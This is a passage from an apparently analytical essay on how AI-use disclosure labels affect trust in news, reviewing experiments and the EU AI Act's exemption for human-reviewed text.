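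The two reviews can both be right, because Licenji and Hoxha summarised the studies in words instead of pooling the numbers, and a single study can easily miss a small effect. If the true effect is the size that Toff and Simon found, an experiment with 100 people in each group would detect it less than a quarter of the time. A reviewer would then see mostly null results even though the effect existed. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, but researchers may be slower to publish null results, which would make the average effect look larger than it is. The most reasonable reading of the two reviews is that disclosure reduces trust slightly on average, and for many individual stories the reduction may be close to zero.

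Kim and colleagues also found that the penalty for an AI label was larger when a person had written the text. Honest newsrooms label only articles that AI helped to make, so the smaller penalty, for accurately labeled text, is more relevant to them.

### Why results differ

The effect of a disclosure depends a lot on its wording, because readers use it to guess how much people were involved. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Licenji and Hoxha likewise found that readers were more likely to be sceptical if a disclosure implied full automation and did not mention oversight.

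Explaining AI use in detail can lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The articles had no disclosure, a single line, or a paragraph that described the software's role, confirmed that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The paragraph lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe to the fictional outlet, while the single line did neither. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed disclosure.

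Forty people is a small sample, and the two disclosures differed in more than length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure said that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which sounds like an additional check. The paragraph-long disclosure added that AI had helped with structure and suggested fact-checks. Participants may have reacted to learning more about what the software did, and the one-line version may have preserved trust because it told them very little.

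The effect of topic is less clear. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 earlier experiments and found that machine authorship hurt evaluations of news about social and political subjects more than news about the environment. Kim and colleagues saw a similar tendency for topics that involve people's values, but it was not statistically significant. Toff and Simon found little difference between stories about *Barbie* and Hunter Biden, though their experiment was too small to be conclusive.

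The effect of disclosure may depend on the kind of text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the messages as written by AI made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. Readers have more reason to care who produced a report that the council voted seven to five, because they can't weigh it on its merits as they can an argument for a policy.

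People in experiments read labels more carefully than people at home. Prajod and colleagues told their participants to read the disclosure before the article. Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn public trust, has tested disclosures on real stories that journalists had reviewed. Its *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes how newsrooms invited readers to say whether the label made them more or less likely to trust the story. The setting was realistic, but only readers who chose to take the survey answered, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. A newspaper could get better evidence by showing the label to a random half of its readers and tracking what both halves read and whether they renew their subscriptions.

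### How often people see labels

Most people rarely notice an AI label on the news. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2025, 19 per cent said they saw one daily and 28 per cent weekly, although 77 per cent used news every day. Simon reports that in the 2026 survey of nine countries, 24 per cent had seen a label in the previous week saying that AI had helped to make content.

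These figures depend on memory, and they don't show whether newsrooms are failing to label AI use or readers are missing the labels. Newsroom policies make the first explanation plausible. Toff and Simon cite the comparison of guidelines at 52 news organisations, in which 90 per cent required some disclosure but 82 per cent did not specify how or in what circumstances.

Newsrooms that use AI without disclosing it do not yet seem to lose much trust. In 2025 only about 15 per cent of people often or always suspected that a news outlet had used AI without a label, though the figure was 30 per cent in Argentina. An editor who discloses therefore accepts a trust penalty that she could avoid for now, and relies on readers to give her credit for it if a scandal makes them more suspicious. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* advises journalists to disclose anyway, but acknowledges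 that disclosure alone may not build trust and that some people treat any use of AI as a warning sign.

### Prejudice or good sense

A fall in trust is reasonable if the reader has less reason to believe the article than before, and unfair otherwise. She has less reason to believe an unreviewed summary, for example, but not the newspaper's Spanish translation.

The editor has compared the translation with the original, and it is accurate. A reader has as much reason to believe it as the English version, so she is mistaken if she trusts it less. But she may not be prejudiced. A label that says only "AI-generated" misleads her by leaving out the most important fact, that an editor checked the translation, and Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that she will assume no editor was involved. If the newspaper tells her what the editor did and she believes it, but she still trusts the translation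 less, that is closer to prejudice.

Now suppose the newspaper's website puts AI-generated bullet points above the English report, and nobody reads them before they appear. They include the pool's closure but omit that the decision depends on a survey of the roof. AI rewrites often lose essential facts in this way, and the reader cannot see what is missing. She is right to trust the bullet points less than the article, so a label that properly warns her would lower her trust in them.

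Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure works. A good disclosure would lower trust in the bullet points but not in the translation. Bare labels seem bad at this, since both Longoni and colleagues and Altay and Gilardi found that they lowered belief in true and false items alike. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment with 433 people in which a label on social media posts about food and health made accurate posts less credible and often even made false ones more credible.

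Toff and Simon's results give some support to the view that readers are worried about missing reporting work, rather than simply averse to machines. Trust fell most among people who knew what reporting normally involves, and so what might be missing, and most of the loss disappeared when readers could see the sources. A list of links would have given people who simply disliked machines no reason to be reassured. However, Prajod and colleagues' participants trusted articles less even when the disclosure promised human review. That promise came from an outlet they had never heard of, in generic corporate language, and no named editor vouched for it. These experiments mostly varied labels and explanations, so they offer little evidence on how naming a responsible person would affect trust.

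### The European Union's exemption for edited text

If a newspaper loses trust by labelling its use of AI while its rivals keep quiet, a law requiring everyone to label would remove the rivals' advantage. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

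The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the AI Act, in force six days earlier, postponed several other deadlines but, as the law firm COBALT points out, did not change this one. The only delay within Article 50 gave developers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, a separate duty from labelling a newspaper article.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that explain what counts as review. Somebody with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, and must at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough, and neither is having an editorial policy. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. These cases are based on the Commission's examples:

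| What readers see | Does Article 50(4) require a text label? |
|---|---|
| An AI summary of a journalist's article on a council decision, which nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor has checked its substance | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| An AI translation of a journalist's article that a person has reviewed | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
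| An approved article that AI then rewrites in substance | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version |
| A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see | No, because nobody has published it |

A newspaper that approves one article and has software rewrite it for five audiences therefore cannot rely on the original approval. The exemption also covers only text, so a realistic AI-generated picture of the pool with a collapsed roof would need a label even if an editor had checked it carefully. Publishers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local paper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

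### Whether responsibility can replace a label

The law treats editorial responsibility as a substitute for a label, and there is a good case for doing so. A label on the checked translation would lead many readers to assume that nobody had checked it. The exemption avoids that and gives publishers a reason to pay for checking, because an article that an editor has properly reviewed escapes whatever penalty the label carries. If newsrooms use AI for nearly every article, readers would soon learn nothing from labels on all of them. A reader harmed by a false report needs somebody to hold responsible more than she needs to know which software the newspaper used.

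Most readers do not seem to accept this exchange. Toff and Simon offered participants a similar one, in which they did not need to know how an outlet used AI "as long as they stand by their reporting". Only 15 per cent of those who had seen no label chose it, and 11 per cent of those who had seen one. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) likewise cites research in which readers wanted to know where content came from even if a person had reviewed it. Without a label, readers cannot tell whether a reporter or AI wrote an article, or how carefully an editor checked any AI work.

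The exemption also relies on review that regulators will find hard to verify. Yu and colleagues argue in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* that human approval is not sufficient evidence of editorial control. Publishers who expect a label to drive readers away have an incentive to call a quick look a review. According to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Commission rules out cursory approval, but media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption.

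The law also does little to make responsibility visible. The guidelines let publishers put the name and contact details of whoever is responsible in a website's terms and conditions, yet they reject terms of use as a place for an AI label because people often don't read them. Publishers can also name a company or a job title instead of a person.

The exemption works for both of the newspaper's articles, since the reviewed translation needs no label and the unreviewed bullet points do. It works less well for a summary that an editor has read for accuracy without noticing that the roof survey is missing. That review can be honest and satisfy the law, but readers still don't learn about the survey. A stricter rule would require publishers who claim the exemption to state beside the article who reviewed it and what they compared it with. This would take a few seconds per article and give readers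 the part of disclosure that seems most likely to help them.

Newspapers can do this without waiting for the law. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment with readers, who suggested short disclosures that open into more detail, general statements about an outlet's use of AI, and labels for articles made without it. The Spanish report could carry a single line saying that AI translated it and naming the editor, with a link to the English original for comparison.
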